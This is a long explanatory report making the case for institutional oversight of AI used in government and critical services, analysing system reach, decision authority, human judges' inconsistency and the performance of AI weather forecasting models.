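# The case for stronger oversight of AI in government and critical services

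## AI in public and critical services, and the argument for overseeing it

Public agencies and critical services (those whose failure quickly endangers life or livelihood) now use artificial intelligence in many ways. Welfare and care agencies use software to work out who qualifies for support and how much they receive. Tax authorities and financial regulators use it to search for fraud, and hospitals use it to score patients' risk of deteriorating. Weather services run forecasting models trained on decades of past observations, trading firms let algorithms place orders, and driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities. A number of lawyers, policy researchers and public watchdogs argue that institutions that neither run nor sell such systems should check them. Critics answer that outside checking is slow and expensive, and that outsiders often know too little about the work to check it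 well.

### How far the use has spread

Each year, US federal agencies must list their uses of AI for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how agencies are run. They listed 3,611 for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise over 2024 at 69%, while Government Executive puts it at 105%. The rates differ because Government Executive starts from a 2024 total of 1,757, while the percentages in the Brookings study imply a total of about 2,130. Neither rate measures only new uses. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency had started to report research uses it previously left out. Without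 NASA, the total would still have grown by about 1,000.

The 3,611 entries include about 9% that agencies had already retired. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives 1,818 as the number that agencies had deployed or were piloting. The count also excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which do not report at all. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify ordinary commercial products in bulk, without an entry for each use, unless the use is "high-impact". Bulk certification matters for the total because an OMB official said that more than three quarters of the major agencies had given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

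The federal government labels AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies applied the label to 445 uses, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test is "extremely narrow," and agencies used it to remove the label from many systems that at first seemed to qualify. The number of federal systems that influence such decisions is therefore probably higher than 445, though some of the 445 are still pilots.

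People depend on the services behind these entries. Brookings found that 17 of the Social Security Administration's uses, about half its list, support service delivery and benefits processing. The Justice Department has 170 that support law enforcement, and Veterans Affairs has 166 in health and medical services.

Hospitals have gone further, at least with predictive AI. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government brief, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year before. The figure comes from a survey that about half of the hospitals answered, weighted to correct for those that did not. Small and independent hospitals lagged well behind. Among independent hospitals, 37% used predictive AI, compared with 86% of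 those in a larger system. About nine in ten of the hospitals with predictive AI used it to estimate risks for inpatients, but its use in billing grew fastest, from 36% to 61% in a year. The survey closed in September 2024, so today's shares are probably higher.

### Four kinds of system

An AI system is usually defined as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce a result, such as a forecast, a piece of text, a recommendation or a decision. *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, gives this definition. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, uses almost the same words. Under both texts, software is AI if it works out for itself, usually from data, how to get from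 input to output.

In a rules-based system, people write the instructions, typically as a chain of "if this, then that" statements, and the machine applies them. The OECD notes that some experts would not call such software AI, and the law firm A&L Goodbody, in its *EU AI Act Overview*, reads the European definition as excluding systems that only execute rules set by people.

When an older person in Australia applies for government-funded help at home, an assessor interviews them and enters the answers in a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, which run from about 10,700 to 78,100 Australian dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. Being placed one level too low can cost a person between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year. The Australian National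 Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as rules-based.

Engineers build a predictive model from past cases whose outcomes they know, such as patients who did or did not return to hospital within a month. They adjust the model until its scores match those outcomes as closely as they can manage. The model then gives each new patient a score. Any pattern like "three admissions in a year means high risk" is stored in the model's numerical weights rather than written down as a rule, so a doctor cannot simply look it up.

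Generative models also learn from data, but they produce new text, images or computer code. The chatbots that federal employees use and the tools that summarise clinical notes are both generative. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI built into their health records, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. The quality of a summary is harder to measure than that of a risk score, which can be checked against what later happens, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit an important allergy.

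An agent is usually a generative model that can also act. It searches, opens files, fills in forms and decides what to do next without a person prompting each step. Governments are starting to use agents. South Korea's science ministry, for example, said in April 2026 that it would build them for administrative work. An agent's mistake may be an action that has already taken effect by the time anyone reads the record of it.

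Inspectors have to check each type of system differently. A lawyer can compare a rules-based system with the statute line by line, if the agency releases the rules. Inspectors have to test a predictive model on cases with known outcomes and repeat the tests as the population changes. For generative models, they need large samples of output and people competent to judge them, and for agents, they need a log of what the agents did. A failure in a rules-based system is therefore good evidence of how agencies handle faults and how many people one fault can affect, but weaker evidence of how easily outsiders would find a fault in a learned model, which is harder.

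How an AI system's output is used matters as much as how the software produced it. A bad AI weather forecast does harm through the people who act on it, such as a mayor who sees no reason to evacuate, and those people can check a second forecast. The Australian algorithm allows no such check, because the level it assigns is the decision.

### Who runs, who sells and who checks

The deployer is the body that uses an AI system in its work, such as a ministry or a hospital. The supplier is whoever builds the system or sells it to the deployer. The AI Act's closest term, "provider", is broader. Under the definitions listed by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, it also covers an agency that commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name. Brookings found that contractors helped build the systems in about 63% of the roughly 1,600 federal uses for which agencies gave the information,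 and in 72% of those that had reached full deployment.

The argument for stronger oversight depends on distinguishing human oversight from institutional oversight. In human oversight, a person reviews, corrects or stops a system's outputs while it is in use. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) gives the example of a judge who decides whether to follow a risk score when considering a defendant's release before trial. In institutional oversight, a body that neither runs nor sells the system checks it as a whole, including whether the agency should be using it. This body has the power to inspect the system and require changes.

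The Australian case has both human and institutional oversight, but each is incomplete. Assessors cannot replace the algorithm's result, even when they think it is clinically wrong, so human oversight is limited to filling in the form. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision, and the department "noted" the recommendation. An ombudsman can inspect and criticise but lacks the power to order changes, which institutional oversight as defined above requires.

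Advocates propose different forms of oversight. Green proposes a review before adoption. The agency must justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight it promises will work, and may not use the system until the public has reviewed and approved the report. Just Security's *Government Use of AI is Expanding* proposes a standing, independent commission to review agencies' own risk assessments, modeled on the commissioners who enforce freedom of information laws in many countries. HKS Student Policy Review's *The Silent Algorithm* asks mainly for public registers and published impact assessments, which would give outsiders information to inspect but would not by themselves give anyone the power to stop a system.

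### The argument

These proposals rest on one line of reasoning, in which "reach" means how many people a single system affects, how severely and how fast it affects them, and to what extent they can avoid it.

1. Some AI systems in public and critical services have such reach that one fault harms many people who cannot avoid it.
2. Checks inside the deploying body do not reliably catch or repair such faults.
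3. Outside institutions with power to inspect these systems, stop them and order redress would catch or repair more of the faults.
4. The gain from this exceeds its cost in money and delay.

Therefore these systems should have more institutional oversight than they now have.

Premise 1 is a factual claim that limits the argument to certain systems, excluding, for example, a ministry's spelling checker. Its wording about avoidance also explains why government should not leave oversight to ordinary pressure from users. A customer who dislikes a bank's chatbot can change banks, which gives the bank a reason to improve it, but an older Australian cannot take her care assessment to another ministry. The OECD similarly says that governments owe the public a greater duty of care than companies do. To deny the premise, a critic would have to show that faults in these systems stay small, that agencies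 undo them before they hurt anyone, or that people can go elsewhere.

Premise 2 is also factual, although people may set different standards for "reliably". Just Security suggests trouble is likely because managers are under pressure to cut budgets and look innovative, and are reluctant to abandon a tool they have paid for. Green adds that a human reviewer at the end of the process gives leaders and vendors someone else to blame. A critic can reply that internal checking is improving, citing the 82% of hospitals with predictive AI that said in 2024 they had evaluated it for accuracy.

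Premise 3 is the hardest factual claim to establish because it compares the current situation with one in which a different institution exists. Just Security, which supports such a body, concedes that judging a tool's risks takes close knowledge of an agency's workflow, which is difficult for outsiders to acquire. The nearest American precedent, a board that reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy, has a mixed record, with a small budget, limited powers and long spells without enough members to act. A critic can challenge premise 3 without defending the agencies, by arguing that outsiders would miss the same faults.

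Premise 4 rests partly on a value judgment. Evidence can improve forecasts of the costs and of the errors prevented, but it cannot settle how to weigh them. Suppose a regulator holds back a hospital warning system for three months of tests. During the delay, some patients' decline goes unnoticed when the system would have caught it, while other patients escape harm from a fault that would have gone undetected without the tests. Two people could agree on both numbers and still disagree about the delay, because one thinks harm an institution causes counts for more than harm it fails to prevent. Critics can already cite sources on the cost side. Brookings lists a risk-averse culture and slow procurement among the barriers to federal adoption, and the OECD counts inaction as a risk in its own right.

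Someone could accept all four premises, and so agree that outside oversight is worth its cost, but still reject the conclusion because the money might be better spent elsewhere. Stronger checks inside the agency might do as much for less, and in some cases it might be better not to use the system, which is Green's view of police facial recognition. The case for more oversight also depends on the rules already in place, which change. Since April 2026, for example, US agencies have had to bring high-impact uses of AI up to minimum risk-management standards or stop them. Defenders of the argument therefore need to show what an outside body would add to rules like these, and why the agencies could not add it themselves.

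Algorithms often predict better than the officials they assist, and Green, a critic of these systems, cites studies that found this. This is a common reply to the argument for oversight, but it doesn't refute premises 1 to 3, because a system that is more accurate on average than the people it replaces can still have a fault that it repeats in every similar case. Accuracy does matter to premise 4. The better a system is, the more people lose by waiting for it, and the more an inspector has to find to justify the wait.

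## Reach: how far one system's errors spread

The first premise of the argument covers only systems with reach, so applying it requires a test for reach. Reach has five parts. The people affected are everyone whose money, liberty or safety depends on the system's output, including those who never use the system. Severity is how much one wrong output harms one of those people. Speed is how many people a fault affects before somebody notices and stops it. Reversibility is how far a later correction can restore what a person lost. Exit is a person's ability to switch to another provider or refuse the system altogether.

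Australia's aged care algorithm scores high on most of these. A government can pay arrears to a person given the wrong funding level, but it can't undo the year an 88-year-old spent without help in the shower.

Other papers use similar criteria. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes that regulators choose which systems to cover by severity, voluntariness, scale and distribution. Its voluntariness criterion combines avoiding a system (exit) with contesting its decisions, which this report treats separately. Distribution, meaning which groups bear the harm, matters for fairness but is not part of reach here. A fault that affects 10,000 widows has the same reach as an equally bad one that affects 10,000 people at random. *HALF* (2025), a method for testing language models for bias, treats irreversibility as a separate criterion of harm,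 with examples such as a late diagnosis or a wrongful judgment that makes a parent lose custody.

### Reach and capability

Capability is how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. A crude model can have much greater reach than a highly capable one that only three researchers use in a laboratory.

Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic for other firms' websites, suffered a large outage in November 2025. Roughly 20% of websites use its services, by its own estimate (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare traced the outage to a module containing a machine-learning model that scores each request for the likelihood that it comes from a bot. The model reads a file listing the traits it should look at. According to Computer Weekly, Cloudflare refreshes that file every few minutes so that it can react to new attacks. A change to database permissions filled the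 file with repeated entries and doubled its size, and the network copied it to every machine through the same quick updates that made the model useful. The fault lay in the file's length rather than in any of the model's predictions.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a chatbot's biases become a problem for society when millions of people use it, even if better models exist. They argue that any reasonably capable language model has biases, such as a habit of arguing one side of a political question. They add that wide use alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though they think its milder harms are almost certainly happening already. Their claim concerns the slow effect of chatbots on opinion, and a system that pays benefits or triages patients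 can do more serious harm.

### A thousand offices or one national system

Suppose a million people depend on a public service. In one arrangement, a thousand local offices serve 1,000 people each, and each office has an independent 1-in-100 chance every year of adopting a faulty rule that wrongs everyone it serves. In the other, one national system serves all million people and has the same 1-in-100 yearly chance of a fault that wrongs them all.

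The expected number of victims, meaning the average over many years, is the same for the thousand offices and the national system. Ten of the thousand offices go wrong in an average year, for a total of 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 victims. The national system has a 0.01 chance of a million victims, which also averages 10,000.

The standard deviation measures how far a typical year falls from that average. For an event that happens with probability *p*, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Variances of independent events add, so the number of faulty offices has a variance of 1,000 × 0.0099 = 9.9 and a standard deviation of √9.9, or about 3.15 offices. At 1,000 people each, that is about 3,100 people. The national system is one event with the same variance of 0.0099, so its standard deviation is √0.0099, or about 0.0995. Multiplying by a million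 people gives about 99,500 people.

| | Thousand offices | One national system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected victims in a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation | about 3,100 | about 99,500 |
| Chance of a year with no victims | about 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance of more than 20,000 victims | about 1 in 650 | 1 in 100 |

The offices' result depends heavily on the assumption that their faults are independent. If offices copy one another's forms or send staff on the same training, their faults tend to occur together. A correlation of *r* between any two offices multiplies the variance by 1 + 999*r*, so even an *r* of 0.1 raises the standard deviation about tenfold, to 31,600. Real offices fall somewhere between the two columns.

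### When the spread matters

A person who depends on the service has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a victim under either arrangement, so neither is better for that person. Anyone who thinks 10,000 separate injustices are exactly as bad as 10,000 simultaneous ones should also be indifferent between the arrangements. The spread matters only if the harm depends on how many people suffer it at once.

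Appeals are the clearest example. Suppose an appeal body can hear 20,000 cases a year and every victim appeals. With the thousand offices, the body falls behind in about one year in 650, and its backlog grows by an average of about three people a year. When the national system fails, a million people appeal at once. The body hears 20,000 of them in the first year, and the last wait 50 years. Averaged over all years, including those without a failure, this adds 9,800 cases a year to the backlog, although the expected number of victims is the same. In practice a government would hire more adjudicators or legislate a remedy, but both take time.

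A widespread error also leaves its victims less able to help one another. A woman whose local office wrongly stops her benefit can borrow from her brother in the next town. If a national system wrongly stops a million payments, his may have stopped too, and the food bank will have many more people to feed.

Other harms may grow faster than the number of victims, such as rent arrears across a whole city, or honest people not applying because they have lost faith in the agency. If, purely for illustration, harm grew with the square of the number of victims, expected harm would be proportional to the variance plus the square of the mean. That is about 110 million for the offices and 10 billion for the national system, or about 91 times as much. Nobody knows the true relationship, and harm can also grow more slowly than the number of victims. A million victims attract journalists, lawyers and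 perhaps a compensation fund, whereas the 1,000 clients of one careless office may get nothing. The national system also has no victims in 99 years out of 100, while the offices wrong thousands of people practically every year, so a government that wanted as many years without victims as possible would choose the national system.

### Human officials err too

The calculation assumes that offices make errors no more often than the national system and that each office treats all its clients alike. Studies of people who decide other people's cases suggest that officials do worse than this.

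About 1,500 administrative law judges hear appeals from Americans who have been refused disability benefits. *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated how often different judges would allow the same typical claim, holding constant the claimant's age and impairment, the hearing office and other factors. The rate could differ by as much as 46 percentage points between a strict judge (5th percentile) and a generous one (95th percentile). Officials said this was unsurprising because the appeals are complex and judges have a lot of discretion. The gap narrowed by 5 percentage points between 2007 and 2015, which they credited to training and quality reviews.

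The raw gaps in asylum cases are wider. The research organisation TRAC, which collects immigration court records, reported in *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) that one San Francisco judge had denied 1.3% of claims over six years and another in the same court had denied 91.6%. Unlike GAO's figures, these do not hold the cases constant, and TRAC warns that judges in different courts may see quite different mixes of valid claims. Still, a 90-point gap within one court is hard to explain by the mix alone.

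Criminal sentencing shows what happens when a binding rule loosens. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) measured how far apart judges in 30 cities were from one another, relative to their city's average. The average spread rose from 18.2 just after the ruling to 27.6 in the last period examined, and in most of the cities sentence length depended increasingly on the judge. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* found that judges' median prison sentences differed by 16 months in Miami but by 64 in Philadelphia.

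A study of bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, found that each magistrate in effect applied a private rule to about a thousand people. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 22,000 decisions by 21 magistrates, about 1,060 each. For each magistrate it fitted a small decision tree, a chain of at most five yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21, the tree reproduced at least 85% of the decisions. But the trees differed greatly, and those fitted to two of the magistrates gave opposite rulings in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or under. When similar cases were matched, the same magistrate gave the same ruling 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time.

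Two features of the method affect those numbers. The researchers set aside the decisions that none of their models could predict, about 18% of the total, which makes the magistrates look more rule-bound than they are. Also, "similar" means similar in the court's data. When the researchers read 100 of the discarded decisions, every one depended on a form error, a charge in another county, or something said at the hearing that the data left out. Such factors may also explain some of the disagreement between magistrates.

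So if a national algorithm replaces officials like these, it removes the injustice of outcomes that depend on who hears the case. This is a strong reason to want one, and the calculation of spread does not weaken it. But consistency does not protect claimants from a bad rule. A claimant who draws a severe judge knows that there are other judges and can sometimes get a second hearing, whereas an algorithm will give the same wrong answer every time.

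Officials are not always independent of one another either. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) examines the immigration courts after the Trump administration dismissed many judges and appointed others. The asylum denial rate reached 94% in June 2026. Three quarters of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout the six years to 2026 had raised their denial rates. TRAC lists other influences, including immigration policy and the kinds of case on the docket, and a higher denial rate is not in itself an error. But hundreds of human decision-makers can shift in the same direction within a few years without software.

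Defenders of central systems also reply that a central fault can be found and fixed once, while scattered errors may go on for decades. Errors in Britain's state pension support this point. Caseworkers had to set manual reminders to review a pension when, for instance, someone turned 80 or their spouse reached pension age, and they often failed to set or act on these reminders. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021) reported an estimated 134,000 underpaid pensioners, with errors dating back to 1985. Those still alive made up about 0.9% of people drawing the older type of pension, close to the 1 in 100 in the example. The department checked its payments by sampling, but the error in any one year was too small to show up in the samples. A former pensions minister and a journalist brought the cases to its attention in 2020.

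Correcting the errors was also slow. The department planned to assign 544 staff, taking experienced people from ordinary pension work that already had a backlog. In the first months, the staff repeated some of the mistakes they were correcting. The department finished in 2025, and *State Pension underpayments* (2025), its final count, lists 130,948 underpayments worth £804.7 million. With a central program, engineers could have corrected the rule in one place and recalculated every pension from the records.

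That advantage exists only if somebody looks for the fault and the agency admits it. Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, ran for years despite complaints. But the reply also supports inspection. Suppose an inspector who examines a faulty rule finds the fault half the time. Inspecting one office then spares an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5 people, while inspecting the national system spares an average of 5,000. The national system may be harder to inspect, but probably not a thousand times harder.

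### Two hard cases

A spam filter used by a billion people affects more of them than any benefits system. Its usual error is trivial, and users can recover the message from the spam folder or change email provider. But even a tiny rate of serious error adds up at this scale. If the filter wrongly hides one message per user per year, and one in 100,000 of those losses does real damage because the message was a job offer or a hospital appointment, the filter causes 10,000 serious losses a year. Senders also have less choice than users, since a small firm whose invoices land in the spam folder cannot choose its customers' filter. The first premise does not normally cover such a filter, because most of its errors are slight and most of its users can leave. It would apply if a court began to send hearing notices only by email.

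By contrast, a risk score that helps a parole board decide which of 200 prisoners to release affects few people and is applied only as fast as the board holds hearings. But a wrong score can keep someone in prison for an extra year, which no one can give back, and a prisoner cannot take the case to another board. The first premise, which concerns one fault that harms many people, does not cover this score. Outside checks on it need a different justification, such as the principle that the state should not take a person's liberty on untested grounds. If prisons across a country bought the same score, the first premise would apply as well.

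Small numbers also make the prison score hard to check. If the score gives 100 of the 200 a 30% chance of reoffending, random variation alone gives the observed rate a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so a true rate of 22% or 38% could easily pass unnoticed in one group's results. The national system at least produces enough cases for anyone who looks to find its faults.

Reporting the five parts of reach separately is more informative than combining them into a single number, because readers can see which parts are high. A single number would also require a judgment about how to weigh a great many small harms against a few large ones. Some risk scales build in that judgment without justification. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a severity scale that puts an event with 1 to 99 casualties at the same level, "substantial",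 as a leak of up to a million people's identifiable data.

### How rules measure reach

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission considers a general-purpose model's impact on the EU market through its reach, among other criteria, when deciding whether the provider should have extra duties. The Act presumes a high impact once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Commission also considers the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold.

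To count reach, Röttger and colleagues propose that large providers report each month how many people sent a model more than a set number of requests. Their definition covers only people who interact with a model directly, so it leaves out anyone who merely receives an automated decision, such as one made by a spam filter. It also leaves out the use of a model in critical settings such as health care. By that definition, the reach of a system like the Australian algorithm would be the number of assessors who fill in the form, and would exclude the older people whose care it sets. The exclusion is sensible because nearly every internet user sees some output of the major models, so counting all of them would not distinguish one model from another. Public agencies do not have this difficulty, since a benefits office, for example, already has a list of the people whose claims its system processed.

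Other rules classify AI systems by use, regardless of how many people they affect. The American "high-impact" label depends on whether a system's output is a principal basis for a significant decision, and the European "high-risk" label depends on whether the system does a listed kind of work, such as sorting job applicants. Both labels can apply to the prison score, but neither distinguishes it from a similar score used on 200,000 people.

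Canada has its federal departments score their own automated decision systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The total places a system on one of four levels, which determine the safeguards it must have. An earlier version of the Secretariat's page described impacts at the lowest level as reversible and brief, and those at the highest as irreversible and perpetual. Under the current guidance, duration and reversibility still help set the level, while a large number of clients is a reason to review the assessment more often.

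The points are spread across so many topics that severe effects do not guarantee a high level. The questions about impact and type of decision account for at most 60 points, about 36% of the total, so a system that scored the maximum on those and zero on the rest would be rated Level II, "moderate impact". Few real systems would score zero on the rest, since a system that decides people's claims usually holds their personal data, and the data questions account for 55 points. Officials who do not know an answer are also instructed to choose the option with the lowest score, so a department that has never checked whether its errors are reversible gets the same points as one that has confirmed they are.

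The Canadian guidance does not include speed or exit among its factors. Exit would hardly help to rank these systems, because few people can take an immigration claim to another government, but speed would. A program that decides 10,000 claims overnight and one that helps an officer through ten a day could have the same answers on duration and reversibility, yet by the next morning a fault in the first would have affected a thousand times as many people as a fault in the second.

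## Authority: the difference between forecasting, advising and controlling

Authority is the extent to which a system's output takes effect without a person deciding. The more authority a system has, the fewer chances people have to stop a fault before it does harm, while the system's reach is how much harm the fault can do. Authority has four levels.

| Level | What happens to the output | Example |
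|---|---|---|
| Forecast | People learn what is likely to happen and work out for themselves what to do | A hurricane's expected track |
| Advice | A person receives a recommended action and chooses whether to take it | A suggestion to replace a pump this month |
| Default decision | The action goes ahead unless a person steps in | A benefit that stops in 14 days unless a caseworker objects |
| Direct control | The action goes ahead before anyone can step in | A driverless car that changes lane |

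Software's level of authority depends on how people use it. A rainfall model gives a forecast when dam operators read its output, but the same model would have direct control if engineers connected it to the floodgates. Software can also have direct control without operating machinery, as Australia's aged care algorithm does. The human override that the Ombudsman recommended would make that algorithm's result a default decision.

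Suppose a system gets 1 output in 100 wrong, and the people who read its forecasts catch nine errors in ten. One output in 1,000 then does harm. If an agency lets the same system act directly, every error takes effect, and the system must make one-tenth as many errors to do no more harm than before. Overseers must also act earlier. They can judge a forecasting system on its record, because people can discount its bad forecasts while the record builds up. When a system has direct control, its errors do harm during that time, so most of the checking has to come before use, through tests, limits on what the system may do, and a way to switch it off. If a system's decision takes effect unless someone objects, overseers must also find out whether that person has enough time and information to do so.

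### Weather: great reach, low authority

A national weather forecast affects millions of people, and errors can lead to deaths. But a model's output goes to forecasters, who decide whether to warn the public, and mayors and households then decide whether to evacuate.

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, assembled from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations. A supercomputer then forecasts the weather by solving the equations that govern air, heat and moisture. A learned model usually starts from the same estimate but does not solve the equations. Engineers train it on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of several decades of past weather, to predict each state of the atmosphere from the one before. It then applies the relationships it learned to today's weather. Training takes a lot of computing, but each forecast takes very little. The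 National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes the two kinds of model as complementary because they make different types of error.

Forecasters usually run a model many times with small variations to produce an ensemble. If 12 of 31 runs show heavy snow, the estimated chance of heavy snow is about 39%.

In December 2025 the US weather and ocean agency, NOAA, launched three operational AI systems. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* gives the agency's figures. AIGFS makes a single 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing that NOAA's physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS) needs. It predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better than the GFS at longer range, but predicts their strength less accurately. AIGEFS is an ensemble of 31 runs and uses 9% of the computing of its physics-based equivalent.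 NOAA says early results show that it extends forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours, but in the same announcement also describes its skill as "comparable" to the older ensemble's, so the gain may depend on the measure. The third system, HGEFS, combines the 31 AI runs with 31 physics-based ones, and it outperformed both the AI and physics-based ensembles on most of the main measures.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves national weather services across Europe, operates an AI system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one, IFS. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that learns from observations alone, without a reanalysis, and can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest readings. ECMWF runs two versions every day, at resolutions of about 100 and 30 kilometres.

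The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models operationally in June 2025, including one from Google DeepMind. According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a DeepMind paper in *Nature* found that the model gave forecasters about an extra day, with three-day forecasts as good as earlier two-day ones. In 2026 the centre added the model to some of the blended forecasts that its specialists consult.

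Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, was an early test. The centre's five-day track errors for that storm were about half its 2020–24 average, according to NOAA slides, and DeepMind's model was as good as the official forecast or slightly better. A year later, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reported that the storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle.

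### What keeps the forecasts in check

Weather forecasts can soon be checked against the actual weather, and weather services publish the results. The National Hurricane Center publishes the errors in its official Atlantic forecasts since 1970, and its annual verification report compares the accuracy of models with that of its own forecasters. In 2025, official track forecasts were more accurate than the 2020–24 average at every range, but intensity forecasts did poorly in a season with three Category 5 storms, according to CIRA (2026), a research institute at Colorado State University.

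Forecasts should be scored in a way that forecasters cannot game. The Brier score, a common choice for yes-or-no events, is the squared gap between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true chance is *q*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Lower scores are better, and only the first term depends on the forecast, so forecasters do best by stating the true chance. A service that exaggerates the chance of every storm to avoid blame for missing one will score worse over time than if it had reported the true chances.

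Outsiders can also score forecasts. Much of the evidence on DeepMind's model in 2026 comes from figures shared by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center. Care assessments aren't scored this way, because no later event shows that the person needed a higher level of help. The argument for a new outside inspector is therefore weakest in weather forecasting.

A second check is to run several models and compare them. If two models have equally large typical errors, averaging them multiplies the typical error by √((1 + *r*)/2), where *r* is the correlation between their errors. The factor is 0.71 if the errors are uncorrelated, but 0.95 if the correlation is 0.8, which is hardly worth the effort. HGEFS probably outperforms each of its two halves because physics-based and learned models tend to make different errors.

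AI weather models resemble one another more closely than physics-based models do. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026) that the AI models they tested tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because the models shared training data. NOAA built its AI ensemble by adjusting the weights of GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, so agreement between NOAA's system and Google's is weaker evidence that a forecast is right than agreement between unrelated models would be. A weather service that retired its physics-based models would lose much of the benefit of comparing forecasts, and the National Weather Service plans to keep its own.

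People issue the hurricane warnings. Dan Brown, who runs operations at the Hurricane Center, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, and that specialists look at live aircraft and satellite data, which a track probability leaves out. DeepMind's model was the top performer for track in 2025, according to ClickOrlando's *The future of forecasting* (2026), and by September 2026 it was beating the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). For tracks, this casts doubt on the claim by Wallace Hogsett, the centre's science officer, that its official forecast is more skilful over many storms than any single model. The case for the specialists now rests more on their ability to spot a bad run and tell the public clearly what a storm may do.

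### Where the forecasts fail

Because learned models might struggle with weather outside their training record, Zhang and colleagues tested AI models on heat, cold and wind records set in 2018 and 2020, including 162,751 local heat records in 2020 alone. ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast beat the AI models at nearly every forecast range. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and the error grew with the margin by which the record was broken.

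Two studies from October 2026 attribute much of that result to the kind of forecast tested. The models that Zhang and colleagues examined each produce a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 44°C, and the local record is 42°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 41°C, so such a model would not predict a record, even though the chance of one is 50%. In an ensemble, about half the runs would exceed 42°C.

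*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler et al., 2026) compares two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. The physics-based ensemble missed 39–45% of record temperatures, meaning that every run was too low, while the AI ensembles missed 9–17% and 11–21%. A standard statistical correction cut the physics-based figure to 9–16%, so a weather service could close this gap without AI, although the AI ensembles still had better Brier scores. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq et al., 2026) tests four AI ensembles and finds that their lead held for heat and cold even well past the old records, but shrank for wind in longer-range forecasts. It also finds that changing the dataset used to check the forecasts can reverse the ranking of models.

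The claim that AI fails on extremes no longer holds for temperature, but both studies cover a single year and neither covers rain or snow.

In February 2026, a blizzard buried the northeastern United States. The GFS had consistently predicted a major storm for New York, while AI models were less certain, according to Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC’s Blizzard* (2026). Because the GFS had a poor reputation and was alone in its prediction, many forecasters waited until two days before the storm to raise the possibility of more than a foot of snow in parts of New York. Central Park got nearly 20 inches.

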